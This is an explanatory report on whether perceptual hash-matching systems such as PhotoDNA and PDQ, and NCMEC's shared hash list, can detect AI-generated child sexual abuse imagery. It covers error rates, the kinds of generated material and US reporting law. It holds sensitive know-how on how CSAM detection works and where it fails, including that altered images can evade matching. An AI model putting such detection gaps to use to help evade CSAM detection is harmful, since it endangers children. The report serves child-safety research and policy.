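# Can shared hash-matching systems be adapted to abuse imagery made by generative models?

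## What hash matching does, and what generative models change

Hash matching finds copies of images and videos that reviewers have already judged illegal. Software computes a short string, the hash, from each file a user uploads and compares it with a shared list of hashes. Platforms use the method mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Because the list contains only hashes, a company can search for the material without keeping any of it. United States law requires platforms to report the CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the country's clearinghouse for such reports.

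People now also make CSAM with generative models, which produce images and video from a text prompt, an existing image or both. The amount is still small compared with older material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that assesses CSAM and distributes hashes of it, recorded 449,298 abuse images in 2025, of which 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Video has grown faster. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In the United States, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 67,000 reports with some link to generative AI in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, although about half of the 2025 reports lacked the detail to show how anyone had used it.

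### Two types of hash

A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file. MD5, an old but still common example, turns a file of any size into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. The smallest change to the file produces a completely different hash. Farid demonstrates this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) with the paper's own title, whose MD5 hash begins 7b2cc72c. Changing "An" to "an" gives a hash that begins 6df033f2. If two files have the same cryptographic hash, they are almost certainly identical, so false positives, innocent files that the system flags as abusive, are very rare. But a platform using these hashes finds only exact copies, and people often change pictures slightly by resizing them or converting them to another format. Fortune (2026) reported that a barely visible change to one pixel hides a known image from "traditional hashing technology", but this is true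 only of cryptographic hashes.

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so that similar pictures get similar hashes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple version. The software turns the image grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, and strings the digits together. A four-by-four grid would give a 16-bit hash.

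To compare two such hashes, the software counts the positions in which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Suppose the list contains the hash 0110 0110 1111 1001, and four pictures arrive:

| Upload | Hash | Differing bits | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resized copy of the listed image | 0110 0100 1111 1011 | 2 | Match | Match |
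| Heavily edited copy | 0111 0100 1101 0011 | 5 | Miss | Match |
| Unrelated picture A | 1110 0010 1011 0101 | 5 | Miss | Match (false positive) |
| Unrelated picture B | 1010 0011 0101 1100 | 8 | Miss | Miss |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 catches the edited copy, but it also matches an innocent picture. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, 697 (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) lie within 3 bits of the listed one. If unrelated pictures had completely random hashes, 1.1% of them would match it by accident. With a threshold of 5, 6,885 hashes would count as matches, or 10.5%. The software compares each upload with every entry on the list, so with a hundred listed hashes and a threshold of 3, about two in three innocent uploads would match something.

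Working systems avoid this with longer hashes. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta has released as open source, has 256 bits. Random pairs of PDQ hashes differ in 128 bits on average, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a trial of the algorithm, repeats its designers' advice to treat a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match. That leaves a wide margin for random hashes, but different pictures can share features that make their hashes more alike. Farid gives the example of two different landscapes, each with blue sky above green hills, which a simple perceptual hash can easily confuse.

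A threshold can sort pictures without error only if the distances between versions of one image never overlap with the distances between unrelated images. Where they do overlap, any setting trades false positives against misses, as McKeown (2025) explains in *Beyond Hamming Distance*. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested a setting meant to recognise more altered copies. It allowed up to 32.5% of the PDQ bits to differ, about 83 out of 256, and 1% of harmless images matched. This setting was chosen for a test and does not indicate what platforms use. A 1% false positive rate would be unworkable on a large platform. Farid considers even one false positive in 10,000 untenable for a service with billions of uploads a day, and that rate would mean 100,000 wrong matches per billion uploads.

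### What a match establishes

With either type of hash, a person first judges whether an image is abusive. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *All-time hash data*, the hotline creates a hash only after assessing an image as child sexual abuse. When the software later recognises that image, or something very close to it, it in effect reuses the person's judgement.

Hash matching cannot classify a picture that no one has assessed. It compares whole images and takes no account of who or what is in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers may. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash for CSAM, which major platforms use, works the same way. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child-exploitation cases, rates such systems as highly effective for known material but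 unable to detect anything new.

Known material here means files that reviewers have seen and hashed, and new material is everything else. Hash matching already missed new material, including photographs of recent abuse, before generative models existed. Generative models can make hashing less worthwhile. Assessing and hashing an image is worth the work when people go on sharing that image for years, but someone with a generative model can make a new picture whenever they want one, and the hash of a picture that nobody shares again will never match anything.

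### Four kinds of AI-generated CSAM

How much a hash list helps depends on what source material, if any, the maker used. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) distinguish techniques that alter an existing image of a real person from complete synthesis, which may involve no real person. For hash matching, it is useful to divide these categories further.

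| Kind | Starting point | Result on first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic image | No particular photograph | Miss |
| Sexualised edit of an ordinary photograph of a real child | A harmless picture that is on no list | Miss |
| New image of a known victim | The likeness of a child whose abuse images are on the list | Miss |
| Altered copy of known CSAM | An image on the list | Match if the change is slight; a heavy change may cause a miss |

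Wholly synthetic images are the clearest case, because there is no earlier picture for the list to contain. Sexualised edits do have an original, often a photograph from a child's social media account, and may remain close to it in hash distance. But the original is innocent, so adding its hash to a list of abuse images would also flag every harmless copy.

Reports from children suggest that such edits are becoming more common. British under-18s can use a confidential service called Report Remove to report sexual imagery of themselves. In the first half of 2026, they reported 420 cases of imagery they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

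New generated images of known victims are the case most likely to mislead, because investigators already know the child well and the list may hold many hashes of images of her abuse. None of those hashes will match a newly generated scene. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuse images have circulated widely. Its analysts have found free downloadable models that offenders trained on those images. An analyst who has seen Olivia's pictures can recognise her in a new one, but hash matching cannot, just as it cannot match photographs of the same object taken from different angles.

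The existing hash list has a chance of catching AI-made imagery on its first appearance only when the image is an altered copy of known CSAM. Ofcom judges that perceptual hashes survive minor everyday edits very well, but warns that image-editing software can change a picture so much that its hash no longer matches, even though a viewer still sees the resemblance. Generative models can make both kinds of change. Offenders have used AI to sharpen old low-resolution abuse images, which should preserve the broad pattern of light and dark, and to turn existing images into new and more extreme ones. NCMEC counted more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI to alter a CSAM file or otherwise engage with it.

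Once a reviewer has found and hashed an image of any of the four kinds, later copies match it as they would any other known image. Whether a reviewer may add it to the list depends partly on the law. In England and Wales, as Mai and colleagues explain, the same statute covers photographs and photorealistic synthetic images, and a separate offence covers drawings and cartoons. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, free-speech protection extends to wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, so a reviewer cannot determine it from the image alone.

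### The argument about harm

Three of the four kinds involve a real child, and the case that they do harm is direct. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) surveys the evidence and describes seven groups of harm. The first is the humiliation, anxiety and loss of control among people whose likeness appears in such images, including survivors whose original abuse images are already on hash lists. Offenders also use fabricated images to groom and blackmail children. Adolescents make them of classmates; in one survey, one minor in ten knew of peers who had done so. Police lose time establishing whether the child in a picture is real and in danger, and a trade has grown up in custom images and the models that produce them. The last two groups concern viewers, who may come to see abuse as normal or may start offending when they otherwise would not have.

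The dispute is mostly about wholly synthetic images. The philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018, before the current generation of image models, that material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful and might prevent offences by giving some people another outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that real children are often involved. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, and developers had trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, where a clinician controls the dose, because people use synthetic CSAM in private, in any quantity, and can make it as extreme as they like.

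Their third answer, that viewing leads to worse offending, has weaker support. It draws on a 2022 survey of CSAM users on the dark web by Insoll and colleagues. Respondents who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. This is a correlation among people who chose to answer, and it concerns CSAM in general. Some population studies have suggested the opposite, though they rely on natural experiments that are hard to interpret. Ó Ciardha and colleagues themselves leave room for research into carefully controlled synthetic material, made without any real child's likeness, as an aid to prevention.

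The burden on investigators is the same whatever the answer to that question, because a realistic picture of a child who does not exist looks like a picture of a real child who needs help until someone proves otherwise. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, predicted that generated images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. By 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation was reporting that its experts could identify some images as synthetic only because they knew the victim and knew the scene had never happened.

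### Possible extensions

Hashing synthetic images once someone has found them is the extension closest to the existing system. The Internet Watch Foundation already adds realistic AI-generated images to its hash list, and in May 2026 Ofcom recommended that certain sites and apps use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. This stops repeat uploads of an image but not the first upload.

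Classifiers are trained models that estimate from a file's content whether it is abusive. They could in principle flag all four kinds the first time they appear. However, nobody has reviewed a new picture before a classifier flags it, so people have to find and correct mistakes afterwards, whereas they review the images on a hash list before any matching happens.

Provenance is another approach, in which the maker of a generative tool attaches a signed record to each file or hides a watermark in the image. Either can help show that a picture came from a model, which matters to police deciding whether to look for a child, but does not show whether the picture is abusive.

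Companies that run an AI model on their own servers can also report what their users ask for, upload and receive, sometimes before an image has reached any other platform. Mai and colleagues point out that developers who release a model for download can no longer see what people do with it, and according to the Internet Watch Foundation, offenders prefer these models.

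## The shared list of known abuse images run by NCMEC

NCMEC keeps a list of hashes of CSAM that its analysts have confirmed, and technology companies can use it to check uploads. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. PhotoDNA is the most widely used hash for identifying known CSAM images.

### PhotoDNA and PDQ

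In 2007 YouTube began using perceptual hashing to find copyrighted video, but technology companies had nothing similar for CSAM. The following year Microsoft, NCMEC and the computer scientist Hany Farid agreed on four requirements for such a tool, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. The software had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of abuse images, and avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable picture content.

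Microsoft began using the resulting tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009 on Bing and its cloud storage service, then called SkyDrive. According to Farid, Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Yearly reports to the CyberTipline rose from just over 100,000 in 2010 to over 20 million in 2020, and NCMEC considers perceptual hashing a major cause of the increase. The rise is poor evidence of how much more abuse material people were sharing, because companies had also become much better at finding it.

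Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public descriptions:

1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the result into 36 blocks, in six rows of six. Each block measures 6 by 6 pixels and overlaps its neighbours by two.
3. In each block it measures how sharply the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. It adds up the increases and the decreases separately, once for the horizontal direction and once for the vertical, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
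4. It strings the numbers from all the blocks together. The hash is 36 × 4 = 144 numbers long, or 1,152 bits.

Researchers usually compare two of these hashes by computing the Euclidean distance between them. They subtract each number in one hash from the corresponding number in the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold for a match, but Steinebach suggests one between 150 and 175. Two hashes would be 150 apart if all 144 numbers differed by 12.5, since √(144 × 12.5²) = 150. Colour matters little because the hash records edges. In one of Steinebach's tests, a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it were only 50 apart.

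PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019, also starts from a small grey version of the picture. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of broad and fine wave patterns of light and dark. The software measures the strength of 256 of these patterns and writes a 1 for each one above the median and a 0 for each one below. It also gives the picture a quality score, so that users can set aside images too uniform to hash reliably.

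A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, compared with 144 for a PhotoDNA hash. Comparing PDQ hashes also takes less computation, because it involves counting differing bits, while PhotoDNA comparisons use squares and roots. Anyone can download and inspect PDQ, whereas Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free of charge under a licence that largely restricts it to organisations dealing with child exploitation.

### From report to list

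If someone flags a photograph that is not on any list and the platform's moderators recognise it as apparent CSAM, the company must report it to the CyberTipline. An NCMEC analyst then examines the file and labels it with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files this way in 2025, bringing the total to 77.1 million.

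From then on, NCMEC's own software recognises the photograph whenever it turns up in another report, and analysts rarely need to look at it again. This protects staff and saves time. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a paper by Australian police and university researchers, estimates that hundreds of thousands of times a year, Australian investigators see material they have already reviewed, because software fails to recognise the copies.

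NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before they add its hash to the shared list. Participating companies receive the hash, and when someone uploads a copy of the photograph to one of their services, the software computes the copy's hash and finds the match. The company can then choose to block the upload at once or have a moderator check it before sending a report to NCMEC, whose software already has the image's hash.

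NCMEC describes a child whose abuse images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives.

Other organisations contribute hashes. The IWF, the British hotline, verified and graded images itself before making all its PhotoDNA hashes available through NCMEC's platform, according to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. Google adds hashes of newly found CSAM, according to its *Transparency Report*. NCMEC runs a separate list called Take It Down for people who fear that explicit images of them from before they turned 18 may be online. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

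In late 2023, nine moderators from Concentrix, an outside firm that reviews content for large businesses, audited NCMEC's main list. Over nearly eight weeks at an NCMEC office in Rochester, New York, they checked the 325,885 videos and 213,037 images then on the list against the federal definition of child pornography. Each file received two independent reviews. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 exceptions, or about one file in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, and neither did another five, which were cartoons or anime. Two videos would not play, and in the last two files the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

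NCMEC commissioned the audit and trained the moderators on its systems. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* says the moderators followed its review protocols but received no direction from NCMEC once the work had begun. The audit's result is good evidence that the list contained very few mistakes in 2023. It is harder to tell how much of the present list the auditors saw, because they counted files while the 12.1 million figure counts hashes, and one file can have hashes in several formats. The audit did not examine how often software matches an innocent upload to a correctly listed image.

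### Who uses the list

Using the list is voluntary. Companies in the United States must report the CSAM they become aware of, but they do not have to search for it. Even companies that have built their own matching tools do not always use them. Apple, for example, developed a perceptual hash called NeuralHash and then abandoned its plan to scan for CSAM with it, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*.

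More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to the CyberTipline. Just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the reports. The hash list goes to 78 companies, less than 4% of the number registered.

These figures, which make participation look low, are only a rough guide to how many uploads companies check, because a single large platform handles more pictures than hundreds of small ones. Some registered companies may host few images or have had nothing to report, and a company can match images without NCMEC's list, since the IWF also supplies hashes directly to its members. Still, an offender whose images are blocked on one platform can try another that does no matching.

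### How much of the circulation is repetition

Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and NCMEC counted 13.9 million (48%) of them as unique. Of the 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million (28%) were unique. On average, each unique image appeared about twice in the year's reports and each unique video between three and four times.

NCMEC's count of 13.9 million unique images can include old images as well as new ones. A photograph that has been on the list since 2012 and appeared in ten reports in 2025 counts as one unique image, as does a photograph taken last week. If NCMEC counts altered copies as separate files, a single old picture may account for several unique images. The number of new images could therefore be far lower than 13.9 million.

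The reports are also a skewed sample of what people share. Companies find many of these files by matching them against lists of known material, so known files are more likely to reach NCMEC. A new image reaches NCMEC only if a classifier, a moderator or a member of the public flags it. Repeated files are probably less common among all the CSAM in circulation than among the files that companies report.

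Even so, hash matching has been worth the effort, because more than half the reported images and nearly three quarters of the videos repeated another file from the same year. Software can recognise these repeats without anyone having to look at them.

### How well the hashes work

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) tested six algorithms, including PDQ and NeuralHash, on about a million ordinary photographs from Flickr. It had to leave out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to that algorithm.

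To measure accidental similarity, the researchers compared each photograph with 50 others chosen at random, making about 50 million comparisons. PDQ did best. Its distances clustered around the expected 128 bits with a standard deviation of about 8, so the usual threshold of 30 is about twelve standard deviations below the average. One pair differed by only 10 bits, but the researchers had removed only exact duplicates from the collection, so those two pictures may have been near-copies. The weakest algorithm, which compares colours, produced three hashes that were each shared by more than 20,000 different pictures.

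They then made seven altered versions of 250,000 of the photographs and compared each version with its original. PDQ handled everyday changes well. Heavy compression moved the hash by about 2 bits on average, enlargement by 6 and reduction to a thumbnail by 18. It did much worse with changes to a picture's layout or framing, some of which moved the hash far past the threshold on average. NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, did better overall. For nearly every combination of algorithm and change, at least one altered picture had a hash very far from the original's, so a good average does not guarantee that the software will recognise a particular image.

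Results from Flickr photographs may not hold for abuse images. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* is unusual in using real case material, with 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% still matched at a threshold of 30, and about 95% kept exactly the same hash. Covering or removing part of the picture again made the results worse. The paper also reports that some bits of the hash were more heavily skewed towards 1 or 0 in the abuse images than in the test material as a whole. Pictures of one kind tend to share features, so tests on random photographs may underestimate how often two different abuse images match.

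Some of these weaknesses can be fixed without replacing the list. McKeown showed in 2025 that one of the worst cases for PDQ comes from the way software compares the hashes. Using a different distance measure removed the problem completely without changing the hashes. Steinebach cites a 2023 notice in which Microsoft said that an update to PhotoDNA deals with some changes of this kind.

Independent tests of PhotoDNA itself are few and rely on less data. Steinebach made compressed, resized and cropped copies of 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders, chosen because their similar poses make the pictures hard to tell apart. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, published a larger test in 2026. They hashed 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every pair.

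| | Steinebach | Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 2,000 similar group photographs | 202,599 celebrity portraits |
| What should match | Compressed or resized copies | Duplicates and near-identical portraits |
| Missed at threshold 150 | About 1.3% | 24.1% |
| Missed at threshold 175 | About 0.5% | 17.8% |
| Wrong matches at threshold 150 | None | 1 pair |
| Wrong matches at threshold 175 | None | 32 pairs |

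The studies' miss rates differ widely at least partly because they counted different things as the same picture. Steinebach's copies all came from one original file. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted 4,629 images as duplicates or near-duplicates, including portraits with different filters and separate photographs in very similar poses. A person might call two such portraits the same picture, but the second is not a copy of the first, and a hash list is not guaranteed to match it. Their result is a fair warning that PhotoDNA can miss lookalike images, but it does not mean that the software misses a quarter of ordinary copies.

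Steinebach also searched for accidental matches in a varied collection of 160,000 photographs, using 600 of them chosen at random. Apart from the colour and black-and-white versions of one picture, the closest pair was 221 apart, well above the thresholds he recommends. The first wrong match in the celebrity portraits was closer, at a distance of 144.

For years, officials and child-safety organisations have quoted much lower error rates. A 2023 European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positives at no more than one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain where it came from. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set the same number as a requirement in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. Steinebach also doubts a claim, which he attributes to NCMEC, that the error rate is less than one in a trillion.

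Whether the new results contradict the old figure depends on whether it counts comparisons or images. The 202,599 portraits make about 20.5 billion pairs, and one false match among them is not far from one in 50 billion comparisons. But the 2008 requirement refers to images, and software compares every upload with the whole list. If the list held a million portraits like these, about one innocent portrait in 20,000 would match something at a threshold of 150, and about one in 640 would at 175.

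Both are rough estimates, and the lower one rests on a single wrong match. Both are also probably too high for most uploads, because few pictures resemble the images on an abuse list as closely as one celebrity portrait resembles another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found no wrong matches in a separate collection of photographs without people. They project that at 175, 16.1% of a set of 100 million faces would match another face in the set. But a platform does not compare its users' pictures with each other, so the length of the list matters more to a user than the number of uploads.

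No independent researcher has measured how often ordinary uploads falsely match the real list, which would settle the matter. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM for help but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper. They cite Meta's statement that its false positive rate in 2024 was 0.12% after appeals. If that is the share of Meta's decisions that were wrong, it cannot be compared with a rate per upload. The figure still suggests that mistakes affect real users even on a platform with long experience of matching.

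All these tests concern accidents and ordinary edits. Steinebach distinguishes this robustness from security, which is resistance to someone who deliberately tries to deceive the software. Researchers have shown that people can defeat perceptual hashes by altering an image so that it no longer matches, or by making a harmless picture match something on a list. Human reviewers can catch the harmless picture, but they don't see images that the software has missed.

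### What outsiders can check

Farid notes that keeping an algorithm secret makes it harder to evade, while opening it lets more researchers improve it. Secrecy now protects PhotoDNA less than it once did, because the code has leaked. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used the leaked code for their tests, and they want companies to publish both the design of such systems and the procedures for testing them. Even with the code, outsiders do not know what threshold any company applies.

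The list is even harder to inspect. A hash does not show what the picture behind it contains, and the public cannot examine illegal images to check that each belongs on the list. This matters because the software will search for any image whose hash is listed. Steinebach points out that someone could repurpose a system built for CSAM by replacing the list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also warns that an attacker could add inappropriate entries to a hash database or delete genuine ones.

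The Concentrix audit shows that outsiders can check the list when the organisation holding the images lets them in. Human review of each match also gives a company some protection, since a moderator would notice if the matched image was a holiday photograph. Neither safeguard lets a suspended user find out which entry on the list caused the match, or whether it was correct.

### Video

Companies use different hashes for video. PhotoDNA for Video applies much the same method as the image version to selected frames, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022). YouTube developed its own system, CSAI Match, which Adobe, Tumblr and Reddit also use. Meta's TMK+PDQF samples 15 frames a second, computes a variant of PDQ for each and combines them into averages that preserve information about timing. The resulting file is about 258 kilobytes, roughly 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash for a still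 image.

A company that uses one of these formats cannot match its uploads against hashes in another. A hash cannot be converted directly, so somebody has to hash the original video again. This is also why *Media Integrity and Authentication* lists the difficulty of moving to a new hash among the weaknesses of such databases. A platform that holds only hashes cannot rehash the videos, so it depends on an organisation such as NCMEC that still has the files.

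In 2022 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on online child safety, began a project to do this with NCMEC, Google and Meta. NCMEC and the nonprofit Thorn first rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in formats that Google and Meta use. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that the total had passed 784,000 by the end of 2025, including 435,000 that year. Part of the 2025 work was a backlog from earlier years. The group has also funded a benchmark, described in its *PHVSpec*, so that outsiders can compare video hashes under the same conditions.

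### New images

None of these improvements helps with an image that NCMEC has never seen. Until a reviewer has confirmed the image and NCMEC has distributed its hash, copies can pass through every participating platform without matching the list. The three reviews also add to the work of listing a generated picture that may never be shared again.

Generated images also make matching less useful inside NCMEC. Matching recognises old files automatically, which lets analysts concentrate on newer imagery, where a child may still be suffering abuse. A newly generated image, like a new photograph, doesn't match any known file, so both go into the same queue.

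## Mandatory reporting through the CyberTipline

NCMEC's analysts can review a new image only after someone has reported it, and nearly all reports come from technology companies. United States law requires companies to report the abuse they know about, but lets them decide whether to look for it and how much detail to include. As a result, the millions of reports that reach the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, vary widely in how useful they are to police.

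### What the law requires

NCMEC set up the CyberTipline in 1998. Congress first required online services to report CSAM that same year, initially directly to law enforcement, and in 1999 it made the CyberTipline the recipient (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*). The duty has been in section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code since 2008. Congress reworded it in the CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018 and extended it in the REPORT Act of May 2024.

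Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18, §2258A*, a company must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent offence. The offences include possessing, sharing and producing CSAM, and buying or selling children. They do not include breaches of the separate child obscenity statute, which matters for some wholly synthetic images. The REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child over the internet for sexual purposes. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to an NCMEC vice president's statement to the Senate (Shehan, 2026, *Testimony of Staca Shehan*). Most of that rise probably reflects the new duty, because few companies had reported trafficking voluntarily.

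A company that files a report must also keep the reported material securely for a year. Before the REPORT Act, the period was 90 days, and police often ran out of time. A report could spend days at NCMEC and weeks in a police queue, and the company might have deleted the evidence by the time a local officer applied for a warrant. The law is vague about what else a company must keep, mentioning "reasonably accessible" data that may give context. Grossman and colleagues heard of one company that deleted everything in an account except the reported content and another that kept the whole account.

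The law does not require a company to search for abuse, as section 2258A expressly states. It also does not require useful detail in reports; NCMEC's technical documentation lists only the type of incident and its date and time as compulsory. Shehan adds that the reporting duty does not require a company to remove the content it reports. Companies have used this freedom very differently. In 2023 Facebook sent 17.8 million reports, Apple sent 267, and the messaging service Telegram sent none.

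### From company to police

Large companies usually file reports automatically, through software that connects their systems to NCMEC's. The form has fields for the user, the time, the file and the internet address the user uploaded it from. It also has boxes to mark a file as a potential meme, as likely made by generative AI, or as viewed by an employee. Small differences in how a company fills in the form can determine whether police are able to trace anyone. One company at first supplied only the addresses users had logged in from, which are less helpful than the upload address.

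NCMEC first tries to work out where the user is. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC forwards most foreign reports automatically. Domestic reports usually go to a federal agency or to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, which coordinate local police. NCMEC can forward a report about a file from a known series within minutes, but analysts can take up to a few days to get to others.

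NCMEC's software also searches for earlier reports that mention the same email or internet address, so that two agencies do not investigate the same person. At the time of the Stanford research, it found only exact matches. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a hypothetical detective who spends half an hour on a report about "bobthecat4" before realising this is the same person as "bobthecat3", whose case the detective had passed to a local police agency weeks earlier.

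NCMEC labels a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, which usually means details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It labels a report "informational" if the company supplied too little, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. More than 10% of the reports companies sent in 2025 had too little information to show where the offence had happened.

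The Task Force then investigates the report, passes it to a local police department or closes it. A report alone rarely identifies the offender. Investigators need a subpoena to get an account holder's name and address from a company, and often a second subpoena for an internet provider. To read the contents of the account, they need a search warrant. Police in other countries usually have to make such requests through a treaty process, which one investigator said takes 12 to 24 months. When Grossman and colleagues were writing, only Britain and Australia had agreements that let their police request data from American companies directly.

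### The Stanford study

Grossman and colleagues, most of them at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed 66 people in 2023 and early 2024 to find out why so few reports lead to an arrest. They spoke to 15 current or former platform employees, 12 people from civil society, eight NCMEC staff, eight current or former American police officers and five foreign officers. The others included federal officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people who make software for police. The researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters and watched an analyst process reports.

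The sample was not random. About a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk, and nearly all the American officers specialised in crimes against children. The participating platforms were already making some effort to find CSAM. The researchers therefore suspect they understated the difficulties facing less experienced police.

The researchers' main finding is that two almost identical reports can lead to completely different cases. Each might describe a user who uploaded one old, well-known abuse image. When police investigate, they find that one user has done nothing else and the other is abusing a child. An officer could not have known from the reports which to pursue first. One investigation that began with a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer told the researchers that many of his big cases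 had come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

Police cannot investigate every report. A single Task Force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, and one case can take months of warrants, interviews and forensic work. By different estimates, 5% to 7.6% of Task Force reports lead to an arrest. According to one officer, 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed over sexual images.

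Many interviewees believed that more than 5% of reports would uncover hands-on abuse if police investigated them fully. Nobody knows the true share, because officers choose which reports to pursue partly by instinct and rarely tell NCMEC what happened. Grossman and colleagues propose that researchers take a random sample of reports and follow each to its outcome. Without such a study, the low arrest rate could mean that most reports are worthless, that police lack the staff to use them, or a mixture of the two.

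The study also found that companies have good reason to report too much. A moderator might see an explicit picture of someone who is 22 but could pass for 17. Reporting it carries little legal risk for the company, since 18 U.S.C. § 2258B protects companies from most legal claims over their reports. If the company doesn't report it and the person turns out to be 17, the company may have broken the law. One platform employee cited a possible fine of $300,000, and the REPORT Act has since raised the penalties. An employee of another company told the researchers, "It's best to over-report, that's what we think", and then asked whether that was right.

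NCMEC has to pass on what it receives, so police must handle the extra reports that this caution produces. Many of these reports are about memes, pictures of naked children that people share as a joke or in outrage. Sharing them is still illegal, but police seldom treat them as a priority. If a company ticks the box that identifies an image as a meme, NCMEC can mark the report as informational and American police can ignore it. Many companies leave the box empty, and an officer may then need several minutes to close each report.

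Hash matching can add to moderators' workload. An interviewee described a company that ran PhotoDNA across its service for the first time and within 90 minutes had more matches than its moderators could review in eight months. Many were false positives. The account is second-hand and doesn't include the false-positive rate, the hash lists or the matching threshold. Still, it suggests that false matches can be a practical problem for a small company despite the very low error rates officials have quoted.

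The study recommends, among other things, a second hash list of pictures that companies keep reporting but that NCMEC has confirmed are legal, for instance because the person shown was an adult. Companies could use it to stop repeated false reports and wrongful account closures. The researchers also asked NCMEC to start using a tool it had commissioned, which has been ready since 2020, to check whether an internet address in a report has also appeared on file-sharing networks used for CSAM. A match would give police a reason to prioritize one of two reports that otherwise look identical.

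### Whether police may open the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches, and a search without a warrant usually counts as unreasonable. The amendment does not apply to a private company acting on its own initiative, but if Congress ordered companies to scan their users' files, courts could treat the companies as government agents and exclude what they found from evidence. Section 2258A therefore leaves searching voluntary.

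Because of the same worry, NCMEC uses calls rather than written guidance to explain to new companies what police need. Its staff told Grossman and colleagues that defence lawyers would use written guidance as proof that NCMEC was directing the companies. A company can lose the advice altogether when the employees who received it leave.

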